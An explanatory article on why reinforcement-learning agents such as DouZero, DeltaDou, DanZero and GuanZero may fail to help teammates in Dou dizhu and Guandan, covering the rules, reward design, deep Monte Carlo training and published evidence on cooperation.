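# Why reinforcement-learning agents may fail to help their teammates in Dou dizhu and other team card games

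## The games and how agents learn to play them

Dou dizhu and Guandan are Chinese card games in which players race to empty their hands and teammates win or lose together. In Dou dizhu ("fighting the landlord"), two players team up against a third. In Guandan ("throwing eggs"), two fixed pairs play each other. *DouZero* (Zha, Xie and colleagues, 2021) puts the number of daily Dou dizhu players in the hundreds of millions, and *Mastering the Game of Guandan with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Regulating* (Yanggong, Pan and Wang, 2024) cites an estimate of at least 130 million Guandan enthusiasts in China.

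Researchers have built programs for both games with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries moves, receives a numerical reward, and learns to favour the moves that bring more reward. DouZero plays Dou dizhu, and GuanZero, built by Yanggong and colleagues, plays Guandan. GuanZero's designers wrote that the earlier Dou dizhu agents showed a lack of cooperation because they were trained "to solely maximize their own WR" (win rate, the share of games won).

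That remark contains an observation and an explanation, and the explanation can be wrong even if the observation is right. An agent may neglect its teammate because it is rewarded for something other than the team's success. But even an agent rewarded for exactly that may neglect its teammate if training never led it to the moves that help. These faults need different fixes, and telling them apart requires a working knowledge of the rules and of how the programs train.

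### Dou dizhu

The pack has 54 cards, the usual 52 and two jokers. Each player gets 17, and three stay face down. The players then bid according to the strength of their hands. Whoever wins the bidding becomes the landlord and picks up the three face-down cards, starting with 20. The other two are the peasants. Suits do not matter. From high to low, the ranks are red joker, black joker, 2, ace, king and so on down to 3.

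The landlord leads with any legal combination: a single card, a pair, three of a kind with or without an extra card attached, a run of five or more cards, and several others. Each player who follows must either play a higher combination of the same type or pass, and may pass even when able to beat the last play. Once both other players have passed, the last one to play cards leads next with any legal combination. Four of a kind, called a "bomb", beats ordinary combinations of any type, and the two jokers together beat everything.

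The landlord wins by running out of cards first, and the peasants win if either of them does. A peasant with bad cards can therefore still win by helping the other peasant run out first, as Zha and colleagues point out. The peasants may not show each other their hands or discuss them, so they can cooperate only through the cards they play.

### Guandan

Guandan has four players, with partners sitting opposite each other. It uses two full packs including jokers, so each player gets 27 of the 108 cards. As in Dou dizhu, players must match the type of combination and beat its rank, or pass. The list of combinations is different, and there is a larger range of bombs because each ordinary rank has eight cards. In each round, one rank is the level card, which ranks above the ace, and its two hearts are wild cards.

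After a player runs out of cards, the others play on until the finishing order is settled, and that order decides how many levels the winning pair climbs. According to *OpenGuanDan* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the pair whose member finishes first wins the round and climbs three levels if the partner comes second, two if the partner comes third, and one if the partner comes last. The losing pair climbs none. A pair wins the match by winning a round at the top level, ace, without either partner finishing last. When a player goes out and nobody beats that final play, the player's partner takes the lead.

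Helping a teammate go out first can therefore reduce the size of a win in Guandan, but not in Dou dizhu. A Dou dizhu peasant who ruins its own hand to help the other peasant go out loses nothing, because the game ends and both peasants win. If a Guandan player does the same and then finishes last, its team still wins the round but advances one level instead of a possible three.

### Two helping moves

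A helping move is a play or pass that gives up some of a player's own progress to raise the team's chance of winning. Two such moves are basic to both games, and small Dou dizhu endings show how they work. In these examples, the peasants are Ann and Bo, and the turn goes from Ann to the landlord to Bo and back to Ann.

A peasant can help a teammate by passing. Ann, a peasant, has just played a king and has 3-3 left. The landlord holds queen, jack and 8, cannot beat the king, and passes. Ann's teammate Bo holds ace, 7 and 5. If Bo also passes, Ann leads her pair of threes and is out, so the peasants win. If Bo plays the ace instead, Bo gets rid of a card and takes the lead, but must then lead the 7 or the 5. The landlord beats it, and neither peasant can beat any of the landlord's remaining cards. The landlord plays them one at a time and wins.

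*Leading a low single card.* Now Ann has one card, a 6. Bo is on lead with 9-9 and a 3, and the landlord holds an ace and two kings. If Bo leads the 3, Ann plays her 6 and they win. Leading the pair of nines is the natural way for Bo to get down to one card, but Ann cannot answer a pair with a single card, so the landlord takes the trick with the kings and then wins by leading the ace. If Bo leads a single 9, Ann's 6 cannot beat it, and the landlord goes out with the ace and then the kings. Bo cannot see the 6, and knows only that Ann has one card and that more cards beat a 3 than any other lead.

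Bo's low card helps Ann because she plays next, before the landlord can interfere. If instead Bo had one card left and Ann led, the landlord would play before Bo and could play a card too high for Bo to beat.

Yanggong and colleagues show two Guandan hands from GuanZero's games. In one, a player with eleven cards, including red and black jokers, passes instead of beating the level card its partner has just played, because the partner has only eight cards left. In the other, a player with twelve cards leads its lowest single to a partner with four cards, although it could have shed five cards at once by playing three tens and two queens together. The partner plays a red joker in response. In both hands, the partners finished first and second.

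A program has to learn when to pass instead of beating a teammate's card, because one that always passed would be a bad partner. Passing is a mistake when the teammate has a hopeless hand or when the player who passes is much closer to going out. Yanggong and colleagues give both as reasons why a player might refuse to pass.

### Agents, rewards and self-play

An agent is the program that makes the decisions for one seat at the table. Its policy assigns a probability to each legal move, given what the player in that seat can see. The reward is a number that the training system gives the agent. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lays out the standard account, in which the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible on average. In card games, the reward comes late. DouZero receives none until the game ends, when the version trained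 for win rate gets +1 for a win or −1 for a loss.

To choose well before then, the agent needs to estimate each move's Q-value, written Q(*s*, *a*), which is the reward the player can expect at the end after making move *a* in situation *s*. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) defines this expectation on the assumption that all the players follow their current policies from that point on. So the Q-value of Bo's low lead, the 3, depends on what Ann's policy does next, and the lead is worthless if she fails to answer it.

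Zhang and colleagues define self-play as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. DouZero uses current or slightly delayed copies to fill both the partner's and the opponent's seats. All the players start out playing almost at random and improve together, with no human games to imitate. The method works very well in many games, though Zhang and colleagues list convergence to suboptimal strategies among its limitations.

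### Deep Monte Carlo, step by step

DouZero learns by deep Monte Carlo. In plain Monte Carlo learning, which is decades old, an agent plays many complete games and estimates the value of each move as the average result of the games that contained it. This requires a table with an entry for every combination of situation and move, and Dou dizhu has too many combinations for that. Zha and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network that takes a situation and a move as input and returns one number, the Q-value. Training repeats four steps.

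1. **Play a full game.** At each turn the program lists the legal moves, and the network for that seat gives each of them a value. The program plays the highest-valued move 99 per cent of the time. In the remaining 1 per cent it plays a random legal move, so that moves with low estimates still get an occasional trial.

2. **Assign the final reward to every move.** The program works backwards from the end of the game and gives each move the sum of the rewards that came after it. Many systems shrink a reward the further off it lies, by a discount factor γ for each step. With γ = 0.99, a move made 30 steps before the end would get only about 74 per cent of the result. DouZero uses γ = 1, no discounting at all, on the ground that early moves are very important. Since only the last step carries a reward, the opening lead of a won game gets the same +1 as the winner's final card.

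3. **Fit the network by squared error.** For each stored situation and move, training adjusts the network to reduce (Q(*s*, *a*) − *R*)², where *R* is the result from step 2. The number that minimises squared error over a set of results is their average. If a low lead in situations that look alike to the network came before 80 wins and 20 losses, the best fit is (80 − 20)/100 = 0.6.

4. **Play again with the updated network.** The new values change which moves come out on top, the new moves change the results, and the cycle goes on.

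Step 2 is crude, since a blunder in a won game also gets +1. The method relies on playing enough games, over which blunders should appear in losses more often than good moves do.

DouZero trains a separate network for each of the three seats: the landlord, the peasant who plays before the landlord, and the peasant who plays after. This suits Ann and Bo, because leading a low card carries different risks for each of them. It also means that each peasant learns the other's habits only through the results of their games.

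Each network receives information that a player could know. For a peasant, this includes its own hand, the cards it has not yet seen, the last 15 moves, and the other peasant's played cards, most recent move, and number of cards left. The inputs therefore contain all the facts behind Bo's low lead, but none of them marks the lead as helpful, so the network has to learn that connection itself. An LSTM (a component for sequences) processes the recent moves, and six further layers of 512 units combine the result with the other inputs.

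Zha and colleagues trained their program for 30 days on a single server with four graphics cards, a modest setup for the field. Three cards ran 45 game-playing processes, and the fourth fitted the model to batches of 3,200 situation-and-move pairs. The program ranked first among 344 on Botzone, an online platform where game programs compete.

Zha and colleagues show one hand with 391 legal combinations. Because agents choose 1 per cent of their moves at random, a player leading from this hand would randomly pick any particular combination about once in 39,000 such turns. The chance is much higher late in a game, when hands are short. But if the network undervalues a helping move early in a game, when there are many legal moves, random play gives it very few chances to correct that estimate.

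### Why so many moves defeated earlier methods

Dou dizhu has 27,472 distinct moves, though the number is usually given as "up to 10,000" to show its order of magnitude. Most of them (21,822) are sequences of two or more consecutive triples, each with a single extra card attached. Guandan's count is of the same order of magnitude. Only a fraction of the moves is legal at any turn, and that fraction changes from turn to turn.

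Two standard methods had already failed at Dou dizhu. Deep Q-learning also estimates Q-values, but it trains the value of one move towards the highest estimate among the next moves rather than towards the game's actual result. The highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high, and the error grows with the number of moves. Zha and colleagues found the method very unstable in Dou dizhu. Policy-gradient methods such as A3C adjust the probabilities of moves directly, usually with one network output per move. Such a network treats three kings with a 3 and three jacks with a 3 as unrelated. DouZero's network takes the cards of the move as input, so what it learns about one of these moves can carry over to the other. In earlier experiments that Zha and colleagues cite, both methods won less than 20 per cent of games against simple rule-based programs after twenty days of training.

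Deep Monte Carlo avoids the upward bias because it fits actual game results. These results are noisy, since one game's outcome depends heavily on the deal, so DouZero plays a great many games to compensate.

### What followed DouZero

DouZero is no longer the strongest Dou dizhu program. PerfectDou overtook it in 2022, and two newer systems have beaten both. Ataraxos, described in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025), combines self-play with search during the game. Before choosing a move, it samples what the hidden cards might be and plays candidate moves forward. VRPO, by Fan and Farina, does not use search. After about 55 hours of training on four graphics cards, it gained an average of 0.152 per deal against PerfectDou and 0.286 against DouZero, over 100,000 deals in each match.

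VRPO is a policy-gradient method, and earlier methods of this kind had failed in Dou dizhu. It handles the large number of possible moves partly by splitting each move into a series of small choices, which cuts the maximum number of options at any step from 27,472 to 35. The size of the game had been an obstacle only to the way people first applied policy-gradient methods.

In Guandan, DouZero's influence is more direct. DanZero, SDMC and GuanZero all use deep Monte Carlo with self-play, and Li and colleagues still recommended the method in 2026 for training a Guandan agent by reinforcement learning. In their trial, sixteen volunteers in eight teams played about a hundred rounds against each of three programs, which did not include GuanZero. DanZero won 34.3 per cent of its rounds, SDMC 39.6 per cent, and GS2, which refines SDMC's strategy by search during play, 42.5 per cent. With so few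 rounds, GS2's shortfall from 50 per cent could be luck, but DanZero's is too large for that. Against the most experienced players, DanZero won only 7 of 32 rounds.

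## Whose win the reward counts

A peasant in Dou dizhu can be said to win when it empties its own hand first or when its side wins. The phrase "own win rate" in the GuanZero designers' explanation could mean either. An agent receives an individual reward only when it empties its own hand first, whereas all teammates receive an equal team reward when any of them wins the game for the team. Both rewards train an agent to maximise its own win rate in one of these senses, but only the individual reward can give it a reason to compete with its partner.

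The landlord has no partner, so an individual reward and a team reward are the same for that seat. They differ for the peasants in every game the peasants win, because only one peasant goes out, and an individual reward would count the game as a loss for the other.

In the earlier ending, Bo can either pass on Ann's king, so that Ann goes out, or beat it with the ace, after which the landlord wins. If a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, a team reward gives Bo +1 for passing and −1 for playing the ace. An individual reward gives Bo −1 either way, because Bo never goes out first, so Bo has no reason to choose the move that wins for the team. If Bo had even a small chance of going out after playing the ace, the ace would have the higher expected individual reward, even though passing is certain to win for the team.

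### A constructed example

The numbers in this example are invented. If an agent playing as a peasant feeds its teammate, by leading low cards and passing on the teammate's plays, the peasants win 90 per cent of their games, and the teammate goes out first in all of those wins. If the agent plays for itself, the peasants win 60 per cent of their games. The agent goes out first in 40 per cent of all games and the teammate in 20 per cent. For simplicity, a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0.

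| | Agent out first | Teammate out first | Landlord wins | Average individual reward | Average team reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding the teammate | 0% | 90% | 10% | 0 | 0.9 |
| Playing for itself | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Under the individual reward, playing for itself is worth 0.4 to the agent and feeding its teammate is worth 0. An agent that learned to play for itself would therefore have learned correctly, and more training would only reinforce that choice. Under the team reward, feeding is the better choice, at 0.9 against 0.6.

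A designer could also mix the two rewards, with weight *w* on the team reward and 1 − *w* on the individual reward. Feeding then earns the agent 0.9*w*, while playing for itself earns it 0.6*w* + 0.4(1 − *w*), or 0.4 + 0.2*w*. Feeding earns more when *w* is above 4/7, or about 0.57. Scoring losses as −1 instead of 0 doesn't change the threshold.

The threshold depends on how much the help achieves. If feeding raises the team's chance of winning by *G* and lowers the agent's own chance of going out first by *L*, it increases the agent's expected reward when *w* is greater than *L*/(*L* + *G*). Here *G* is 0.3 and *L* is 0.4. If feeding raised the team's win rate only from 60 to 65 per cent, with *L* unchanged, *w* would have to exceed about 0.89. A small share of individual reward can be enough to discourage help that brings the team a modest gain. With a pure team reward, where *w* is 1,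 any gain for the team is enough to favour feeding.

### What the Dou dizhu programs count as a win

DouZero's final reward is +1 or −1, depending on what Zha and colleagues call "whether the agent wins or loses a game". Under the rules, one peasant's win is also the other's, so the reward counts the team's win, although the quoted wording alone could also describe a reward for an individual win. Zha and colleagues count wins by team in their results too. They report that when DouZero plays against itself, the landlord wins 41.59 per cent of games and the peasants win the other 58.41 per cent.

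One of the hands published by Zha and colleagues also fits a team reward. A peasant plays three sevens with a 4 attached, and its partner passes, although they judge that the partner's cards were good enough to win without help. The first peasant later goes out. A team reward makes a win by either peasant equally good for the partner, while an individual reward would give it no reason to pass up a hand it could win.

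DeltaDou, an earlier program that searches ahead before each move, also scores by team. In *Delta Dou*, Jiang, Li and colleagues give the winning team 1 point and the losing team −1, doubled for every bomb, and both peasants receive their team's score. They do not state exactly what number their network trains on, but Zha and colleagues, who ran DeltaDou with its developers' help, report that it trained on points. The GuanZero remark about agents trained only for their own win rate cites both DeltaDou and DouZero, so it is wrong about DeltaDou's objective.

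Jiang and colleagues use "winning percentage" in both senses. In their matches against other programs, it is the share of games a team won. They also plot it for each of the three seats during training, and there a peasant's figure appears to count only the games in which that peasant went out first, because otherwise the two peasants' curves would be identical. They say one rise in the curves occurred because the peasant after the landlord learned to feed the other peasant, who plays next. A peasant rewarded only for going out first would have had no incentive to learn this.

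The third program, described in *Combinational Q-Learning for Dou Di Zhu* (You, Li and colleagues, 2019), is harder to classify. For each decision, it first divides its hand into combinations and then chooses one of them to play. Its reward is +1 when "the agent wins the game" and −1 when it loses. The paper's rules section uses "wins" for the individual player who goes out, so the reward could be individual. But in the same section, You, Li and colleagues write that the landlord pays the stake to both peasants if either of them wins, and conclude that the two must cooperate.

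You et al. also describe each agent as training with the other two "as opponents". This is probably a loose description of their training method, independent Q-learning, though taken literally it would make the peasants rivals. In independent Q-learning, each agent learns Q-values from its own observations and moves, and treats the other players as part of its environment. Two peasants can learn this way and still receive the same +1 when either goes out. A team reward is the more likely reading, though the wording does not prove it.

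Teammates can still share the same interest when rewards differ among the players. In *AlphaDou* (2024), a Dou dizhu program that also learns to bid, the landlord's reward is twice that of each peasant, but the two peasants receive equal amounts. This matches the way players settle a game for money, where a winning landlord collects one stake from each peasant and a losing landlord pays one to each.

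Botzone, the platform on which DouZero ranked first, scores each program partly on its own play. The winner gets 2 points, and each program also earns a small bonus for the combinations it plays. A single card adds 0.01, a bomb 0.10 and the two jokers together 0.16, while a pass adds nothing. If each peasant kept its own bonus, it would have a slight reason to play cards when it should pass. Botzone removes this rivalry between the peasants by giving both the average of their scores. The bonus still slightly favours playing over passing, but for the team as a whole. Zha and colleagues trained the version they entered on wins and losses alone, not on this score.

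### Guandan rewards the size of the win

In *OpenGuanDan*, Li and colleagues give both members of the winning pair the same reward at the end of a round. The reward is +3, +2 or +1, depending on how many levels the pair climbs, and the losers each get the negative of that number. At the top level, ace, the reward is 0 if the winner's partner comes last, because that result does not win the match. Li and colleagues took this design from DanZero.

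This is a team reward, yet it can favour a play that wins fewer rounds. In another constructed example, a pair wins 90 per cent of rounds when one player sacrifices its hand for its partner, but that player always finishes last, so each win scores +1. Steadier play wins 75 per cent of rounds, with the winner's partner third, and each win scores +2. If every lost round scores −2, the sacrifice averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 and steady play averages 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1.0, so a player who declines to sacrifice its hand is doing what is best for the pair.

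Li and colleagues report 1,000 games between DanZero and SDMC in which each program won 50 per cent of the rounds, but DanZero won only 42.4 per cent of the games. DanZero's wins were smaller. In 20.9 per cent of all rounds it won with one partner finishing last, against 10.6 per cent for SDMC. The finishing order alone doesn't show whether those partners had given up their hands to help or had received too little help.

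In Guandan, "win rate" can therefore refer to rounds or to whole matches. Yanggong and colleagues measured GuanZero by the share of single rounds it won, which treats a one-level win and a three-level win as equal. They do not give a formula for GuanZero's training reward, but their main measure of success is also a team win rate, because only a pair can win a round.

### Win rate against points

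Zha and colleagues trained two versions of DouZero, which show how much a shared objective can change a team's play. One version learned from wins and losses, and the other from points, with a base score of 1 that doubles each time anyone plays a bomb. In both versions, the peasants win or lose together.

The agents trained on win rate played bombs freely, even in games they went on to lose, while those trained on points were cautious with them. A bomb gives its owner a good chance of taking the lead, but it also doubles the points the losing side loses. The doubling doesn't change the reward of an agent trained only on wins.

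Suppose the peasants have a 30 per cent chance of winning with one point at stake, and playing a bomb would raise that chance to 35 per cent but double the stake. The bomb is the right play for maximising win rate but not for maximising points, because it lowers each peasant's expected score from 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40 points to 2 × (0.35 − 0.65) = −0.60.

When a side is almost certain to win, an unnecessary bomb doubles the points but adds nothing to the win rate, so only a reward based on points encourages it. Zha and colleagues note that their agents trained on win rate do not try to play extra bombs in this situation.

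Each version did better on the measure it had trained for. When the two played each other, the version trained on points won only 43.8 per cent of games, averaged over both sides, but finished ahead by about 0.07 points per game. Against DeltaDou, the version trained on win rate won 58.6 per cent of games, compared with 52.5 per cent for the version trained on points, but it scored only 0.15 points per game, compared with 0.26. A gap of six percentage points in win rate is large for a game that depends so heavily on the deal, though Zha and colleagues call these differences slight.

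The choice of objective can also change when a peasant should help. Suppose a peasant needs to play a bomb to take the lead from the landlord before it can feed its partner a low card. If only wins count, the bomb is worth playing whenever it improves the team's chances. If points count, keeping the bomb and accepting a small loss may be better for both peasants. This might look like a lack of cooperation even though it is the better choice under the shared reward, so one has to know what the team was trying to maximise before calling a missed helping move a mistake.

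### What this means for the GuanZero claim

Under a team reward, the peasants' interests cannot conflict. Li and colleagues write a player's payoff for each ending of the game as *u*, with a label for the player. With a team reward, *u*(Ann) equals *u*(Bo) for every ending, so their expected payoffs are equal whatever strategies the three players use. Any change in Bo's play that raises Ann's expected payoff therefore raises Bo's by the same amount. If Bo misses a move that would have made the team more likely to win, Bo lowers its own expected payoff.

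In the prisoner's dilemma, the players' rewards conflict. Two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns a higher reward whatever the other player does: 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. In a single game, agents that had learned perfectly to maximize their own rewards would both defect and get 1, although both could have had 3. More training would not help, because neither has made a mistake about its own reward. If each player instead received the sum of the two rewards, cooperating would earn 6 against a cooperator, compared with 5 for defecting, and 5 against a defector, compared with 2 for defecting, so the conflict would disappear.

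For the peasants in DouZero, *w* is already 1, so there is no individual reward to remove. The same is true of DeltaDou's points and DanZero's graded rewards in Guandan, and probably of Combinational Q-Learning. The two Dou dizhu programs that the GuanZero designers cite were not maximising how often an agent went out first, which is what "own win rate" would have to mean for the designers' explanation to work. If those agents fail to make helping moves that would raise their team's expected reward, they have not learned to maximise the reward they were given.

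## What has been observed of cooperation

The GuanZero designers' remark about a lack of cooperation does little to settle whether the Dou dizhu agents miss many helping moves. Yanggong and colleagues present it as something they noticed, without saying which games they watched or which moves they had in mind, and they report no measurement of cooperation for DeltaDou or DouZero. They do measure how often agents pass to a teammate, but only for GuanZero and for agents that choose moves at random. They criticize the design of the earlier Guandan programs for not encouraging cooperation, but do not say whether those programs cooperate in play.

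The remark could still be right, since people who know a game well may notice bad teamwork long before anyone measures it. Other researchers have published game records, win rates for each role and results against human players, which allow a partial check.

### Signs of weak cooperation

The most direct evidence that agents cooperate poorly comes from Combinational Q-Learning, which reports 717 games between its agents and 20 people, about 35 games per person. When a person was the landlord, the two peasant agents won about 30 per cent of the games. When a person was a peasant, the landlord agent won about 60 per cent. The paper concludes that its landlord was stronger than its peasants and that the two peasants had difficulty cooperating.

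The results are better evidence about how well the landlord was played than about cooperation. In the game records that You and colleagues published, one person plays with two agents. A person playing as a peasant therefore had an agent for a partner, and the landlord agent won 60 per cent of games against that mixed pair. The mixed pair thus won 40 per cent of games against an agent landlord, while two agents won 30 per cent against a human landlord. Both the landlord and one of the peasants changed between the two results. If people played the landlord's cards better than the agent did, two agents would win less often against them even if the agents cooperated just as well.

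Zha and colleagues later ran the published version of the program against itself, and its peasants won 47.6 per cent of games. The mixed pair won only 40 per cent, which is surprising if the agents' main weakness was working with each other. But the two figures come from separate experiments, perhaps with differently trained versions, and the people may have been weak players or unable to predict how an agent would play.

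In one of the complete games that You and colleagues print, agents play both peasants against a human landlord. The game shows how easy it is to misjudge teamwork from a record. The landlord has two cards left when one peasant leads a straight, 5-6-7-8-9. The landlord passes, and the second peasant beats its partner's straight with 6-7-8-9-10, then leads a pair of 5s. The first peasant covers these with a pair of 2s and leads a pair of 10s. The landlord then wins by playing the other pair of 2s.

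By the time one peasant beat the other's straight, the peasants could no longer win against correct play. Both jokers had gone, so the landlord's 2s would beat any single card or pair the peasants led, except their own 2s, and neither peasant could get rid of its hand without leading such a card or pair. Beating the partner's straight therefore made no difference, and neither did leading a pair to an opponent with two cards, although both plays look like blunders.

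Zha and colleagues include two of DouZero's mistakes in an appendix. In one, DouZero plays the landlord, who has no partner, so the mistake has no bearing on cooperation. In the other, the landlord plays a 2 and has three cards left. The peasant who plays before the landlord holds the black joker, which beats a 2, but passes. The landlord had the red joker, so the peasants would have lost anyway, but Zha and colleagues still judge that the black joker was worth trying in case the other peasant held the red one.

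That pass was a missed chance to stop the landlord, and a selfish player would have wanted to stop the landlord too.

It is also hard to say how bad the pass was. The other peasant still had all 17 of its cards, so if the 20 unseen cards were randomly distributed, it would have held the red joker 85 per cent of the time. But it had just passed on the same 2, which it might not have done with the red joker in hand. The size of the mistake depends on how often DouZero's peasants hold back a red joker in such positions.

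### Signs that the agents do help

DouZero's published games also contain moves that help a teammate. In one ending, a peasant is on lead and its partner, who plays next, has one card left, which is the problem Bo faced in the earlier example. The network's three highest-rated moves are all low single cards. Leading a 3 has a Q-value of 0.971, and leading a 4 has a Q-value of 0.808. With a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a Q-value of *q* corresponds to a win probability of (1 + *q*)/2, so the network estimates about a 99 per cent chance of winning after the 3 and 90 per cent after the 4.

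Zha and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because another 4 had not yet been played. A partner holding it could beat a 3 but not a 4. The partner's card was no higher than a 4, so the 3 was the right lead.

The high value for the 3 is also hard to explain with an individual reward, but it is only the network's estimate. Zha and colleagues do not report replaying the position to see how often each lead wins.

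A pass in another of their games is stronger evidence, because the record contains enough to work out what would have happened if the player had not passed. The landlord has one card left, a 10. A peasant with a 10 and a 9 leads the 10. Its partner, who plays before the landlord, could beat it with a queen, an ace or a 2, but passes. The landlord cannot beat a 10 with a 10, so the peasant leads again and wins by playing its last card, the 9.

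If the partner had taken the lead, the peasants would have lost. The partner held a 3, a 5 and an 8 that did not fit into any larger combination, and the landlord would have beaten whichever it led first. The partner could have known that passing was safe, because the only cards left in the other two hands were a 10 and a 9.

Few published examples are as clear. In a game that Zha and colleagues present as a win through cooperation, the landlord starts with a bomb and both jokers. At the end, one peasant passes on its partner's pair of sixes, and the partner goes out with a pair of queens. The pass was sensible but did not decide the game, because if the peasant had beaten the sixes with its pair of sevens, the partner would have played next and could still have gone out with the queens. The pass on three sevens and a 4 described earlier did not decide its game either, by Zha and colleagues'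 own account, since that player's hand was good enough to win alone.

A peasant can also play well for the team while repeatedly beating its partner's cards. In the first of the randomly chosen games that Zha and colleagues print, DouZero plays all three seats. Near the end, one peasant plays an 8 and its partner covers it with a bomb of four fours. The partner then leads a pair of threes, the landlord plays a pair of eights, and the first peasant plays a pair of tens. The partner beats the tens with a pair of 2s and then plays its last card, a 6, which wins the game for both peasants.

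The bomb had made the win certain, leaving the player with two threes, two 2s and a 6. Both jokers had gone, and the unseen cards could not form another bomb, so nobody could beat the 2s. The player could lead the threes, use the 2s to retake the lead if necessary, and finish with the 6. A simple count of how often players pass on a teammate's card would record both the bomb and the 2s as failures to cooperate.

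*DanZero* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes a sacrifice in a Guandan game in which two DanZero agents played against two people. One agent is on lead with a 4, a pair of eights and a straight. Its partner has one card left, one opponent has one and the other has two. The four unseen cards are a 10, a queen and two kings. Playing the straight would leave the agent with only three cards, but its next lead would very probably let an opponent go out. The agent instead breaks up the straight and leads a 10. Its partner can then go out if it holds a higher card and the opponent between them does not beat the 10 first.

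This is a helping move in the full sense, because the agent gives up a five-card play to make it. But Lu and colleagues do not report the Q-values of the other leads or the result of the hand, so the example does not show that the 10 was the best card to lead.

Lu and colleagues also describe a position in which an agent does not sacrifice its hand to help a partner with only three cards left. It plays three of a kind with a pair and keeps its red joker for later, partly because an opponent probably holds bombs. They count this as good judgement too, and conclude that DanZero has learned when to cooperate and when to play "selfishly". That may be true, but without a measured effect on the team's results, one could call almost any choice skilful, whether or not it helped the partner.

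### Win rates by role

Zha and colleagues also report that DouZero's advantage over other programs tended to be larger when it played the peasants. Against DeltaDou, for example, it won 68.4 per cent of games as the peasants and 48.7 per cent as the landlord. The researchers suggest that DouZero's peasants may have learned cooperation skills that other programs lack.

These figures should be compared with a baseline, because the peasants had the easier side in these matches, in which nobody bid to be landlord. When DeltaDou plays itself, its peasants win 58.8 per cent of games. When all three players choose their moves at random, the peasants win 65.4 per cent of games without cooperating.

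A fairer comparison starts with DeltaDou on both sides and replaces one side at a time. Replacing the peasants with DouZero's raises their win rate against DeltaDou's landlord from 58.8 to 68.4 per cent, a gain of 9.6 points. The same replacement adds 7.1 points against DouZero's landlord. Replacing the landlord with DouZero's adds 7.5 points to the landlord's win rate against DeltaDou's peasants and 9.9 points against DouZero's. DouZero therefore improved on DeltaDou by about as much as the landlord, who plays alone, as it did as the peasants, who play as a team, so this comparison does not single out cooperation as the source of its advantage.

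The same calculation works for other programs in the tournament, including the rule-based program RHCP and a network that Zha and colleagues trained to copy the moves of top-league human players in 226,230 games. The table gives the gains in percentage points, averaged over the two possible opponents.

| Program that DouZero replaces | Peasants' gain | Landlord's gain | Peasants' win rate when the program plays itself |
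|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaDou | 8.4 | 8.7 | 58.8% |
| Network copying human players | 15.5 | 16.4 | 59.3% |
| RHCP | 30.5 | 22.4 | 50.3% |
| Combinational Q-Learning | 36.4 | 25.6 | 47.6% |

The gap between the two gains depends only on how each program does against itself, because the matches between different programs enter both averages and cancel out. DouZero's peasants win 58.4 per cent of games against DouZero's landlord, 10.8 points more than Combinational Q-Learning's peasants win against their own landlord, and the two gains, 36.4 and 25.6, differ by the same amount. Each win rate comes from 10,000 deals and is uncertain by about one point, so chance could explain the gaps in the DeltaDou row and the row below it, but not the gaps for RHCP and Combinational Q-Learning.

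Zha and colleagues' suggestion therefore fits the weaker programs better than it fits DeltaDou. According to You and colleagues, RHCP scores a play only by how well it divides the player's own cards, so its choices take no account of a partner. As expected of such a program, RHCP does worse relative to DouZero as the peasants than as the landlord. Combinational Q-Learning has an even larger gap, which agrees with the impression You and colleagues formed from their matches against people.

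Cooperation is not the only possible cause, because each role learns at its own pace. In training by You et al., the landlord started far behind the peasants and then caught up. In DouZero's training, the peasants began slightly ahead and pulled further away. Better teamwork could explain that growing lead, but so could a landlord that improved more slowly for unrelated reasons. All these comparisons also replace both peasants at once, so a new pair may win more often simply because each peasant plays its own cards better.

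### Guandan matches against people

Lu and colleagues report that the Guandan program DanZero played more than 100 games against ten people and won 60 per cent on average. In later matches against people, run by Li and colleagues, it won 34.3 per cent of its rounds.

DanZero's two results differ by 26 points, too much to attribute to chance in samples of about a hundred. The format does not explain the difference either. A game, as Lu and colleagues use the term, runs over several rounds, and longer matches tend to magnify an advantage, so a team that won only a third of its rounds should win fewer than a third of its games.

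The opponents probably differed in strength. Lu and colleagues do not say how experienced their ten players were. Li and colleagues recruited two pairs with less than a year's experience, three with one to two years and three with more than three years. DanZero won 43.2 per cent of its rounds against the beginners, 36.4 per cent against the intermediate players and 21.9 per cent against the advanced ones. Li and colleagues add that the volunteers sometimes made errors with the unfamiliar software, so the programs' true win rates may be slightly lower.

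The overall figures also understate how much weaker DanZero was than GS2, the most successful of the three programs in those matches, because Li and colleagues deliberately gave GS2 and SDMC more matches against experienced players. If DanZero had faced GS2's mix of opponents and kept the same win rate at each level, it would have won about 33 per cent of its rounds.

Neither the 60 per cent nor the 34 per cent measures teamwork alone. In both tests, two copies of a program faced two people. When the agents lost, they may have cooperated badly, misjudged the opponents' cards, or broken up their own hands at the wrong time. DanZero also uses handwritten rules for the exchange of cards between rounds, in which the losers give up high cards and get low ones back. Poor exchanges would make it lose rounds even if its learned teamwork were sound. No person played as an agent's partner, so these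 matches do not show whether the agents can help a human teammate.

### How to measure cooperation

A direct test would look for helping moves that an agent should have made but did not. A researcher would take a large number of games, not chosen for interest, and find the turns at which a player could have passed on its partner's card, or led low to a partner with few cards left, but did something else.

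The player could not see the other hands, so it would be unfair to judge its choice by the actual deal. The researcher would generate many deals that fit what the player knew, giving more weight to those in which the others' earlier moves make sense. The case of DouZero's black joker shows why the weighting matters. Counting unseen cards alone gives the partner an 85 per cent chance of holding the red joker, but the partner's pass lowers that chance.

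A program would then play each deal out from that point, once after the move the agent chose and once after the helping move. The difference in the team's win rate is how much the team loses when the agent doesn't help. Suppose an agent beats its partner's king and the team wins 52 per cent of the playouts, whereas passing wins 57 per cent. Passing would have raised the team's win rate by five percentage points, so the agent missed a chance to help. If passing wins only 50 per cent, the agent was right to beat the king.

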